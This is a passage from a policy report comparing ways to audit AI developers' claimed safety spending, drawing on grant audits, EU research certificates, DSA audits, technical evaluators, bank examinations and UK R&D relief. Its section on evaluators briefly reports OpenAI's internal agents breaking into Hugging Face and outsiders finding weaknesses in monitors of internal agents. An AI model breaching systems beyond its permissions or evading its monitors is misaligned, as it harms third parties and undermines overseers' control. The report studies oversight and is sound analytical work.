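Federal agencies had long known that the quality of these audits varied, but they had not chosen audits for review at random. The National Single Audit Sampling Project was meant to provide a proper estimate of audit quality. Its director described it to a Senate subcommittee (Monaghan (2007), in *Statement of Hugh M. Monaghan*). Reviewers took a random sample of 208 of the 38,523 audits submitted between April 2003 and March 2004, and read the auditors' working papers on the federal programmes. They oversampled recipients that had spent $50 million or more, since there were only 852.

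| Quality of audit | Large recipients (96 audits) | Other recipients (112 audits) | Estimate for all audits | Share of grant dollars in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 92.9% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 4.8% |

"Acceptable" included audits with small flaws that the auditor only had to avoid next time. An audit of limited reliability needed correction before anyone could safely rely on it. Most of the unacceptable audits had problems so serious that readers couldn't rely on the auditor's opinion about at least one major programme. The exceptions were nine audits of large recipients, where the main fault was in the reporting. Typically, the auditor had claimed to cover a programme as a major one but had not done so.

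The two ways of counting give very different impressions. Costello (2007), in *David Costello Statement*, speaking for the association of state boards that license accountants, called it encouraging that 92.9% of the grant money was in acceptable audits. That figure is somewhat too high because large recipients accounted for 99% of the dollars in the sample but only 84% of the dollars in all the audits. Reweighting the results to match gives about 87%, which is still much higher than the 48.6% from the other count.

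For AI developers, the results for large recipients are probably the most relevant, because a company with $600 million of safety spending would be far above the $50 million line. But the share of dollars does little to reassure someone reading one report about one company, because 23 of the 96 large audits were unacceptable. Even without the nine reporting errors, 14 of the 96 were substandard, or about one in seven.

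The auditors' most common failing was not documenting required work. In 47.9% of the large audits and 59.6% of the others, the files didn't show that the auditors had done all the required tests of compliance with programme rules, or why a test didn't apply. For tests of the recipient's internal controls over compliance, the figures were 34.4% and 61.6%. Reviewers also found 22 audits in which the auditors had left out findings they should have reported.

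Monaghan and the other reviewers judged only what was in the files. They treated a test as unsupported if the file had no evidence of it, so some auditors may have done more than they got credit for. The project also didn't recheck the recipients' spending, so its results don't show how many of the bad audits, or of the good ones, gave a clean opinion to a recipient who had misspent the money.

The reviewers thought that a lack of due professional care contributed to most of the deficiencies. GAO warned that such audits could give "a false sense of assurance". The project recommended requiring 16 to 24 hours of special training before anyone carries out single audits, and giving agencies better ways to penalise poor work. Two or three days might be enough to learn the rules for grants, which the White House budget office publishes in a yearly supplement with advice on testing compliance.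 It would not be enough to learn to judge machine learning research, and AI safety has no such supplement.

These results show that a licence and detailed published rules don't guarantee that the auditor does the work. Accountants might still do better with safety spending, because the problem seems to have been carelessness more than difficult subject matter, and an accounting firm would presumably take more care over a famous AI company than over a small town's housing grant.

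The data are also more than twenty years old, and nobody has repeated the study. According to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024), the budget office had not designated anyone to conduct a new government-wide review since 2007, although federal guidance recommends one every six years. The *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act*, which became law on 23 December 2024, made the reviews compulsory and gives agencies three years to finish the first one. In February 2026 the budget office still had no progress to report to GAO on choosing an agency to lead that review.

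In the meantime there are only partial checks. The housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG) did desk reviews of 51 single audits submitted between April and June 2025 and found problems with report quality, data quality or timeliness in 23. This result isn't comparable with the 2007 figures, because desk reviews cover only the submitted reports and a late report isn't necessarily a bad one.

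Single audits find problems, but some go unresolved for years. From 2017 to 2021, recipients spent $6.97 trillion in direct federal awards, and GAO linked $1.17 trillion of it to severe findings that recurred over several years. In 2021, 213 findings from 2015 or earlier were still unresolved. A law on safety spending would need to make someone responsible for acting on an auditor's findings, or a developer could receive the same criticism every year without fixing the problem.

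### Certificates for European research grants

European Union research grants are closer in subject matter. Universities and companies claim back the costs of research staff, equipment and travel, and for larger claims they must submit a certificate from an independent auditor. The certificate is an agreed-upon procedures report, based on a fixed list of checks of items such as pay records and hours worked.

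The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, later checks a sample of the spending itself. For 2024, it examined 99 projects and found measurable errors in 26 of them, according to Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish information service for the EU research programmes. Ufuk Avrupa doesn't separate claims that came with a certificate from those that didn't, so the 26% describes research claims in general and isn't a failure rate for the accountants who certify them.

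Staff costs were wrong in 24 of the 99 projects. Some recipients had used estimated costs instead of actual ones, charged for days when the employee was absent, or claimed for researchers who were on another organisation's payroll. The EU had recently simplified the calculation by replacing hourly rates with daily ones, but recipients misapplied the new rules in 5 of the 34 projects under the newer programme, and in 3 of those they claimed the wrong amount as a result. The court also found costs incurred after the reporting period, missing documents and wrong exchange rates. Equipment costs were wrong in 4 of the 12 projects where it checked them.

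The accountant in the previous example could catch almost all of these errors by comparing timesheets with holiday records or recomputing a rate. They are worth catching because a developer's safety spending would go largely to staff and equipment, and its employees would be at least as likely to make such mistakes in the first few years.

The court also checks whether costs were connected to the project and necessary for it, which is the closest equivalent to checking whether safety money paid for safety work. Only four transactions failed this check. Two of these were for conferences that had no direct link to the project or that included unnecessary social activities. The low number may mean that researchers rarely charge unrelated work to a grant, or that auditors notice a conference with a suspicious programme much more easily than an experiment that belongs to another project.

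The court's most recent annual report, from October 2026, puts the error rate for EU spending as a whole at 3.8% in 2025, up from 3.6% the year before (Apelblat, 2026, *The devil in the details*). The court treats anything above 2% as material, and gave an adverse opinion on the spending for the seventh year in a row. The rate is a share of spending and covers farm subsidies and regional development as well as research, so it isn't comparable with the 26% of research projects that had errors. Ineligible costs and projects are among the most common problems.

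If 3.8% of the $600 million a developer reported as safety spending were ineligible, its ratio would fall from 20% to 19.2%. A dispute over dual-purpose work could change the ratio far more.

The EU is trying to move away from counting costs. Under lump-sum grants, which made up 15% of its research grants in 2024, it pays a fixed amount for agreed work and checks the project's content instead of receipts. The European Commission wants lump sums to cover at least half of the main research programme's budget for new calls by 2027. But Ufuk Avrupa reports that the Commission had not yet completed any technical reviews of projects after payment. It had paid one Dutch biomedical project in full even though the recipient had not reported some budget changes.

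The EU's pandemic recovery fund also pays for milestones instead of costs, and the court found that the targets in some payment requests for 2025 had changed without explanation. If a law required AI developers to complete certain safety projects instead of spending a certain amount, accountants would not have to check hours and rates. But people who understand the research would have to do nearly all of the checking, and developers would have a reason to change their targets to match whatever they had finished.

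### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

Grant auditors mostly deal with costs, but accounting firms also sign opinions on technical matters under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors assess whether the platform met its obligations under the act, which range from publishing figures on the content it removes to assessing whether its recommendation algorithms endanger elections or children. The overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and auditors who can't reach a conclusion on a point have to explain why.

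The act doesn't reserve this work for accountants, but it does require independence, professional ethics, technical competence and proven expertise in risk management. For the first round of reports, published in late 2024, Meta and Google hired EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, which worked under ISAE 3000. X hired the consultancy FTI, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI systems.

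An accounting firm is well placed to check many of these obligations. It can confirm that a platform published its figures on time, recount a sample of them, and check that users had a way to complain. The firm would find it much harder to judge whether the platform's measures against the risks it identified were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as Article 35 requires. For a recommendation algorithm, it would have to work out what users would have seen without the measures, and whether the difference did them any good.

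Safety spending is easier to judge than this in one respect, because a spending claim doesn't promise that the work was effective. But in both cases, a large firm's signature mainly shows that the firm considered itself competent. Someone with technical knowledge would have to examine the same evidence to find out whether the firm was right.

The act makes technical competence a legal condition for doing the audit, in addition to the profession's own rules. A law on safety spending could copy this, and a stricter version could require the audit report to name the people who made the technical judgements and describe their qualifications.

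### A complete file on an untested classification

Accountants have a good case for a large role in checking safety spending. They need a licence, which a state board can take away. Government auditing standards required them to keep records that would let another experienced auditor examine the same transactions. Officials needed such records for the 2007 study, in which they picked 208 audits at random and found that many were bad.

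Accounting firms also have to control the quality of their own work. PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* includes requirements for accepting engagements, for ethics and independence, and for the resources a firm needs. AICPA's *Statements on Quality Management Standards* include rules for engagement quality reviews, in which someone outside the team evaluates its main judgements before the firm issues the report. An accounting firm that attested to safety spending would already have these controls in place.

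Penalties are the weakest part of the case. At the time of the 2007 study, agencies could refer bad auditors to the licensing boards, or suspend or ban them from federal work. Some of the project's participants told the reviewers that agencies rarely started suspensions or bans because they thought the process would be slow and expensive. The study suggested fines as a possible alternative, and the licensing boards promised a better system for handling referrals.

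The main objection is that most of these safeguards test whether the auditor followed the right procedure. In the example of the chatbot researcher, the file would contain the contract, the bank transfer, the timesheets, the chip logs and a signed proposal. A second partner at the firm would find it complete, and so would a government reviewer using the methods of 2007, who would look only for documented tests. Neither would ask whether the experiments were about honesty in AI systems or about customer complaints, and more documents of the same kind wouldn't help.

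Documentation could still help. For each large project, the file could record who decided that it was safety work, what that person knew about machine learning, which experiments they looked at, and what would have changed their mind. Another expert could then challenge the decision using that evidence. An accounting firm with nobody able to make such decisions could still attest to the payments, dates and allocation of shared costs. It would have to say clearly that it had taken the company's classification as given, and the company could not honestly advertise the result as audited safety spending.

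## What technical auditors can and cannot judge

An accounting firm could bring in specialists who evaluate machine learning experiments, or a law could assign the whole audit to such specialists. At the end of 2026, most of those outside the AI companies work for a few small organisations that test models and their safeguards. None of these organisations appears to have audited a developer's spending, so any assessment of how well they would do it is partly guesswork.

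### Who they are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff. METR is well funded, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, said the organisation's top priority was developing the science of evaluation, not auditing. Whether it also did audits would depend partly on hiring enough people to do them without taking staff away from the science.

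Other groups specialise. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Redwood Research has worked alongside METR inside OpenAI.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, advocates for auditing but is not itself an auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its co-founder Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, describes it as a think tank trying to make outside audits of the most advanced AI effective and universal. It is also working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Around its launch, it had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according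 to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Bigger firms have started to take an interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic teamed up with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. A consultancy can supply plenty of staff, but it would have to recruit experts from the same pool as everyone else, which the paper describes as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff. The six companies looking for external auditors under the White House accord may well compete for the same few dozen people, even before anyone asks auditors to examine spending.

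### What developers let them see

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly sent a model questions and tasks through an interface and studied its answers. This can reveal dangerous abilities, but not how much the developer spent on safety. In 2026, some evaluators began doing "embedded" assessments, in which they work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases, and METR has since reported a third.

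| Company and date | Who went in | For how long | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported March 2026 | One METR employee | Three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| OpenAI, reported October 2026 | One METR and one Redwood employee | Three weeks | OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents for misbehaviour |

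The two studies of monitoring found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about. This is good evidence that a couple of skilled outsiders can learn a lot in three weeks, at least when they are trying to break something. A successful break-in is nearly proof of a weakness, but people can still dispute the purpose of an experiment however long an auditor examines it.

The Hugging Face investigation more closely resembles a spending audit, because the investigators had to reconstruct past events from records. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyze. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators gave much of this work to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted work cost about $400,000. The investigators also couldn't look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. A spending audit can't start without such data,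 specifically the job logs from a computing cluster.

Auditors' access may improve. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want those evaluators to see whatever an employee doing similar work would see, and want the developer to give reasons for any refusal. They suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether developers keep their commitments on pacing. A minimum share of compute for safety could easily be one of those commitments. For now, the developer still decides whom to let in and for how long.

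### Testing a sample of computing jobs

Suppose an auditor does get the logs from a large cluster's scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips. These logs record who started each job, when, on how many chips, for how long and under which project label. Suppose also that the developer from the earlier examples, which used 750 million chip-hours in a year, labels 90 million of them (12%) as safety work, and that the law requires 10%, or 75 million.

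The auditor should first find out whether the log is complete, which an accountant could do just as well. A chip that runs all year provides 8,760 hours, so the 750 million hours in the log would take about 86,000 chips. If the purchase records show 100,000 chips, the company had 876 million hours available, and 126 million are missing from the log. The unaccounted-for chips may have been broken or switched off. They may also have been training a model on a cluster with a separate log, in which case safety's share is 10.3% at most.

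The auditor next draws a sample of jobs to check. Jobs range from quick tests that may take a few minutes on one chip to training runs that take millions of chip-hours, so a random sample of jobs would consist almost entirely of quick tests. It is better to draw chip-hours at random, say 400 of the 90 million, and look up the job each hour belongs to. The company shouldn't learn which jobs are in the sample until the auditor has copied the records. SecureBio takes a similar precaution when it tests models, keeping some of its questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

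For each job, the auditor then looks for the code that ran. A well-kept log identifies the exact version of the code and a settings file. These show which model the job trained or tested, on what data, and what the training rewarded. An engineer has a big advantage over an accountant here. For the chatbot researcher whose paperwork was in order, an engineer might find that the training data came from customer complaints and that the training rewarded high ratings from subscribers.

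The code has to match the written record of the experiment. Real research tends to leave traces of failed runs, changes of plan and arguments in the comments. A two-page memo with none of these is suspicious, especially now that a language model can write a convincing one in a minute. The dates in the record matter more than the prose, provided they come from a system that the research team can't edit.

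The auditor should read the documents before interviewing anyone, so that they know what to ask. The researcher can explain what question the experiment was meant to answer and what the team would have done if the result had been the opposite. The auditor should separately interview someone who used the results. If only the product team used them, the company needs to justify the safety label with more than the project's topic.

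Finally, two engineers judge the purpose of each job without seeing its label or each other's answer. Mixing in some jobs with other labels helps, because engineers who know that every job was labeled as safety work will tend to find a safety purpose in each one.

Suppose they conclude that 340 of the 400 hours, or 85%, were for safety. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

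1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

So between 81.5% and 88.5% of the 90 million hours were for safety. That is 73 to 80 million hours, or 9.8% to 10.6% of the company's compute. The best estimate, 10.2%, is just above the legal minimum, but the auditor can't rule out that the company fell short. Making the margin small enough to determine whether the company met the minimum would take about 1,800 sampled hours.

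Even the smaller sample would take one person more than twelve weeks to check, if the 400 hours belong to 250 different jobs and each job takes two person-hours. That is four times as long as METR's employee spent at Anthropic, though the cost would still be trivial for a company that spends $3 billion a year on research and development.

The margin of error covers only sampling error, not jobs that the auditors misjudge, and misjudging one large job can matter more than all the sampling error. Suppose the developer trains its next commercial model for 10 million chip-hours, tests it for dangerous abilities every few days, and labels the whole run "safety evaluation during training". About 44 of the 400 sampled hours would fall in this job. If the engineers wrongly accept the label, the true figure is 74% instead of 85%, and the company's true ratio is 8.9%.

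This trick is fairly easy to catch, because the settings file would show that nearly all of those hours went into training and very few into tests. A subtler company would include a reward for honest answers in the training itself. The run would then be partly safety work, and the engineers would have to decide how much of it to count. A sensible auditor would examine every very large job and sample only the rest, so that the judgements involving the most money at least get the most attention.

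Idle machines are harder to spot, because everyone involved may be telling the truth. Suppose the company reserves 5,000 chips for its safety researchers all year and the log counts reserved time. That adds 43.8 million hours logged as safety, nearly half of the 90 million. About 195 of the 400 sampled hours would trace to a real safety team with real experiments, so they would pass. But if the chips were busy only a fifth of the time, 35 million of those hours were idle. Removing them from both the safety figure and the total lowers the ratio from 10.2% to 5.8%.

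Usage logs would show whether chips reserved for safety research sat idle, but they wouldn't settle whether the company acted in good faith. Researchers who try out ideas as they go leave chips idle while they think, and a company could keep chips busy by running the same safety test ten thousand times. The rules for the ratio would have to specify whether reserved time counts, and the auditor would still have to check what the busy chips were running.

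### Can experts tell safety work from other work?

A competent engineer who has read the code, the memo and the interview notes may still not be able to tell whether the job was safety work, though all of this assumes they can. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general abilities. On many of the tests, the more capable models scored better. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the ordinary way and present the higher score as progress on safety.

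For a spending audit, a better score on a safety test is poor evidence that a project was for safety. The paper studied tests rather than projects, so it doesn't show that such a project had some other purpose. A project can be a sincere attempt to make models safer even if a larger model would have achieved the same thing. The result can also have value despite the correlation, since a capable model that gives less dangerous medical advice is safer in that respect.

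A cheaper approach would be to have a language model sort a company's publications into safety and other work. The sorting would be consistent, and anyone could repeat it. But companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications is probably much higher than its share of spending. Each paper also counts the same, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. This method is therefore close to useless for checking a spending claim, though a language model with access to the internal records could pick out labels that look odd.

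The most helpful evidence would be a study in which several experts classify the same projects independently, to see how often they agree. Nobody appears to have published one. Westover and Sheffield wanted their definition to lead experts to the same classifications, but that doesn't show that it does.

The raw rate of agreement could also mislead. Suppose the two engineers in the example had given these answers about the 400 sampled hours:

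| | Second engineer: safety | Second engineer: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: safety | 300 | 40 |
| First engineer: not safety | 40 | 20 |

They agree on 320 of the 400, or 80%, and both put the share of safety work at exactly 85%. It looks like a solid result. But two people who each said "safety" 85% of the time at random would agree on 74.5% of the hours anyway (0.85² + 0.15²). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

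(0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.22, the engineers barely agree on what counts as safety work, and their identical totals are a coincidence. Counting only the hours that both accept gives the company a ratio of 9.0%, while counting every hour that either accepts gives 11.4%. The legal minimum is 10%, so whether the company passes depends on how the disputed fifth is counted.

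An accountant bound by attestation standards would have to decline at least the classification part of the engagement, because the criteria wouldn't be suitable. A technical auditor has no such rule and might simply report 85%.

The law could count only work that both engineers agree is safety work. The company would then report "at least 9%", and it would have a reason to keep records good enough to persuade the second engineer. Written rules with worked examples might also raise agreement. To test this before any law is passed, ten experts, some from the companies and some from elsewhere, could each classify the same 200 projects in a few weeks.

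High agreement among experts wouldn't be fully conclusive either. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators, many of whom share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the people they evaluate. Ten such experts might agree almost perfectly that a project is safety work, while a legislator worried about chatbots and children would say it is not. The panel should therefore include people likely to object.

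### No licence, and few shared rules

Kalkar and colleagues report that there are no criteria or institutions yet for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators, although California plans to start registering AI auditors by 2029 and other bills would go further. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for qualified external evaluators, but in June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts what the qualifications should be (*Call for participants*, 2026).

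*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites several surveys of the field which found that auditors also lack shared standards, tools and legal protections. In a spending audit, the lack of common rules on evidence would cause the most difficulty. One auditor might sample 50 jobs and another 2,000, or one might accept a researcher's word where another wanted the code, and both could publish a report with the same headline finding.

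The closest thing to a professional standard is AEF-1, whose full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for its launch event, calls a collaborative network of leading independent evaluators. The first version dates from December 2025. SecureBio, which helped to write it, sets out its five headings and how it tries to satisfy each:

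- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for versions of the model close to the one that customers will get, as well as versions without safety filters. If the access wasn't good enough, the public report has to admit it.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Payment never depends on the result, no developer has control over the work, and SecureBio discloses who funded it. The standard also bars people who hold shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, from evaluating it, according to Kalkar and colleagues.
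- **Autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. The developer sees the report beforehand and can point out confidential information.
- **Transparency.** The report states which tests the evaluator ran, with which settings, and what the results were.
- **Sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold dangerous details or trade secrets, but the developer can't use this to hide bad results. The report has to indicate whether the missing parts affect the conclusions.

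Most of this would suit a spending audit very well. An auditor who couldn't see the job logs for one of the company's clusters would have to say so, and the company couldn't redact the number of relabelled jobs. The redaction rule is arguably stronger than any protection readers of an ordinary accountant's report have.

AEF-1 is mostly about the conditions under which evaluators work. None of its five headings covers evaluators' qualifications, how much evidence a conclusion needs, or what records they must keep so that others can check it. It is also voluntary, and evaluators judge for themselves whether they meet it. SecureBio deserves credit for publishing its practices, but readers must take its word that it follows them, roughly as they must with developers.

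No official can draw a random sample of AI evaluations and read the working papers, as reviewers did for the 2007 study of American grant audits, so nobody would know if one in seven were substandard. The lack of outside review also matters for security. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, and that it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The disclosure was honest and useful, but a company would probably want an independent assessment before handing over the complete logs of its research.

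Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their staff by slipping in samples with known answers. In a spending audit, someone outside the team could easily add twenty invented projects to the sample, each with code and memos. Some would be product work labelled as safety work, to see how many of those the auditors catch. This would test the auditors' judgement directly, which a review of the paperwork can't do.

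### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has already created a market for technical audits without defining who is qualified to do them. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to get a yearly bias audit, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the tool's maker, but needs no licence or exam.

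The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one, as DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* outlines. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, objects to the name "bias audit" because the calculation covers only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

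Few of these audits were published. Researchers who looked at 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

An employer largely decides for itself whether its software falls under the definition, so these counts don't show how many employers broke the law. A missing report may mean that the employer ignored the law, that it uses no such tool, or that its lawyers read the definition in a way that excluded its tool. This ambiguity is the "null compliance" of the study's title. An AI developer that could decide which projects were safety work would have much the same freedom.

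Most of the tools in the published audits cleared the 0.8 threshold, although other research suggested that many tools on the market would not. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing the favourable audits and withholding the rest. A bad audit could attract a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might well advise that breaking Local Law 144 was safer than publishing one. Penalties under a safety spending law would have to be high enough that withholding a bad report cost more than publishing it.

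In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks among the reasons. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

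The Comptroller was checking the city, not the bias auditors, so this doesn't prove that the auditors were incompetent. Missing reports on safety spending would be easier to catch, because only a few companies would owe one and everyone would notice if OpenAI didn't file. But the audits would be much harder. A bias auditor in New York mainly has to divide one percentage by another, and anyone with the same data can check the answer, whereas a spending auditor has to decide what thousands of experiments were for.

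## Government examiners as the checkers

Government examiners can inspect a company without its consent or a contract, unlike accounting firms and technical auditors, which the company usually pays. Here "examination" means an inspection that officials carry out under a legal power, not the accountants' engagement of the same name.

An examiner could demand a developer's job logs, and the developer would break the law by refusing. The developer doesn't choose its examiner or negotiate a fee, though some agencies charge the firms they supervise on a fixed scale. Examiners can also order a company to correct problems they find, and they face little risk of being sued over their mistakes.

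The public usually learns less from an examination than from an audit. American bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish their own ratings, partly because a bad rating could start a run. An AI developer has no depositors, so a law on safety spending could require examiners to publish much more, except trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

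### How a bank examination runs

Government examiners inspect state-licensed banks in the United States every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Well before each visit, they read the bank's regular filings and the previous report, decide which parts of the business look riskiest, and request records. Then they pull a sample of loan files, judge for themselves whether each borrower is likely to repay, and compare their grades with the bank's. They also test the bank's controls and interview its managers.

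The examiners then rate the bank on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They score each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They discuss their findings with the managers and send the board a report on what the bank has to fix. They ask for progress reports and check again at the next visit. If the bank still hasn't acted, the agency can move from a private written agreement to a public order, fines or a ban on individual managers.

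Regrading loans is the step that would help most with checking safety spending. An examiner who rereads a loan file has to judge its substance, much as someone checking safety spending has to judge whether an experiment on chatbot honesty was safety research. Bank examiners learn to do this by reading files from many banks. An examiner who visited all six companies in the White House accord would see how each separates safety work from other work, and could ask why one company counted a kind of project that the other five left out.

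### What happens when examiners leave

In 1983 the federal agency that supervised savings and loans, or thrifts, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in the supervision department, 37 chose not to move, and most of the other 11 were junior administrators, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Two field agents had to watch almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. In 1986 the agency sent in 250 staff from around the country to examine them.

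*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses the episode as a natural experiment, comparing these thrifts with thrifts in other districts that had the same rules but had kept their examiners. The thrifts with hardly any supervision made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. An earlier version of the paper reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once the outside examiners arrived.

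Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns in similar institutions that had a different supervisor, so a slump in the region's oil-dependent economy is a less likely explanation. The study is good evidence that having examiners is better than having almost none. It doesn't show how many are enough, and the thrifts' risk-taking was a different kind of misconduct from mislabelling research. Still, AI developers now have no examiners for their spending, so Dallas is a closer comparison than a well-staffed agency would be.

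### Two examiners, one bank

Examiners also disagree with each other. Many state-licensed banks alternate between state and federal examiners in a rotation that the law fixes in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Because neither the bank nor the examiner picks the date, a consistent difference between the ratings must come from the examiners.

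The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied identical rules. State examiners partly undid the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks whose state examiners were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between federal and state examiners to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in the industry, as an explanation.

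If officials who use a long manual and a five-point scale differ this much about the same bank, officials with a new definition of safety research would probably differ more. A state might also be lenient with a developer that pays a lot of local tax. The rotation would be worth copying. Six companies are too few for such statistics, but two teams of examiners could classify the same few hundred projects at each company, and the agency could publish how often they disagreed.

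### Problems that examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had both federal and state examiners when it collapsed in March 2023. The following month, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The Fed blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also found that its own supervisors hadn't fully recognized how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find problems, they didn't do enough to make sure the bank fixed them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

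On 8 May 2023, California's regulator published its own report on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. According to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), both the regulator and the Federal Reserve promised tougher supervision afterwards. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the leading AI developers have grown faster.

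A minimum safety spending ratio has the advantage that legislators could attach an automatic payment to any shortfall. Bank examiners have to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to justify an order, and they can delay by sending another letter with another deadline. An automatic payment would not depend on an official's willingness to act. American health insurers already face a similar rule, though somebody still has to discover the shortfall.

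### Britain's research tax relief

British companies can get tax relief or cash for spending on research and development. A project qualifies only if it seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field couldn't easily resolve. The company applies this test to its own work before it claims, and the test is much like the purpose test for safety spending discussed earlier. Claims rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, according to HMRC, the tax authority.

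HMRC's estimate of error and fraud in R&D tax relief for 2020–21 rose from 3.6% to 16.7% after it began opening enquiries into small and medium-sized companies' claims at random, as ICAEW's *HMRC half of all R&D claims by SMEs at least partly non-compliant* reports. The later figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and the accounting firm Azets' *HMRC annual report 2025-26*.

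| Tax year | Estimated error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, earlier estimate | 3.6% | £336 million |
| 2020–21, with random enquiries | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | About 5.3% | Projection |

About half of all claims contained a mistake, but HMRC saw signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth of those it examined. HMRC disallowed almost one in three of the sampled claims in full because no qualifying research had taken place, according to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. Advisers had encouraged companies to make dubious claims, and one company claimed for creating a vegan menu in a pub.

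The rate has fallen a lot since then. HMRC doubled its staff for this work, set up a unit to tackle abuse of the relief, and made companies submit more information with each claim. Parliament also changed the rules of the scheme, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall the examiners caused. Some of the fall came from companies that stopped claiming. Claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by 23% in one year, from 71,905 to 55,325.

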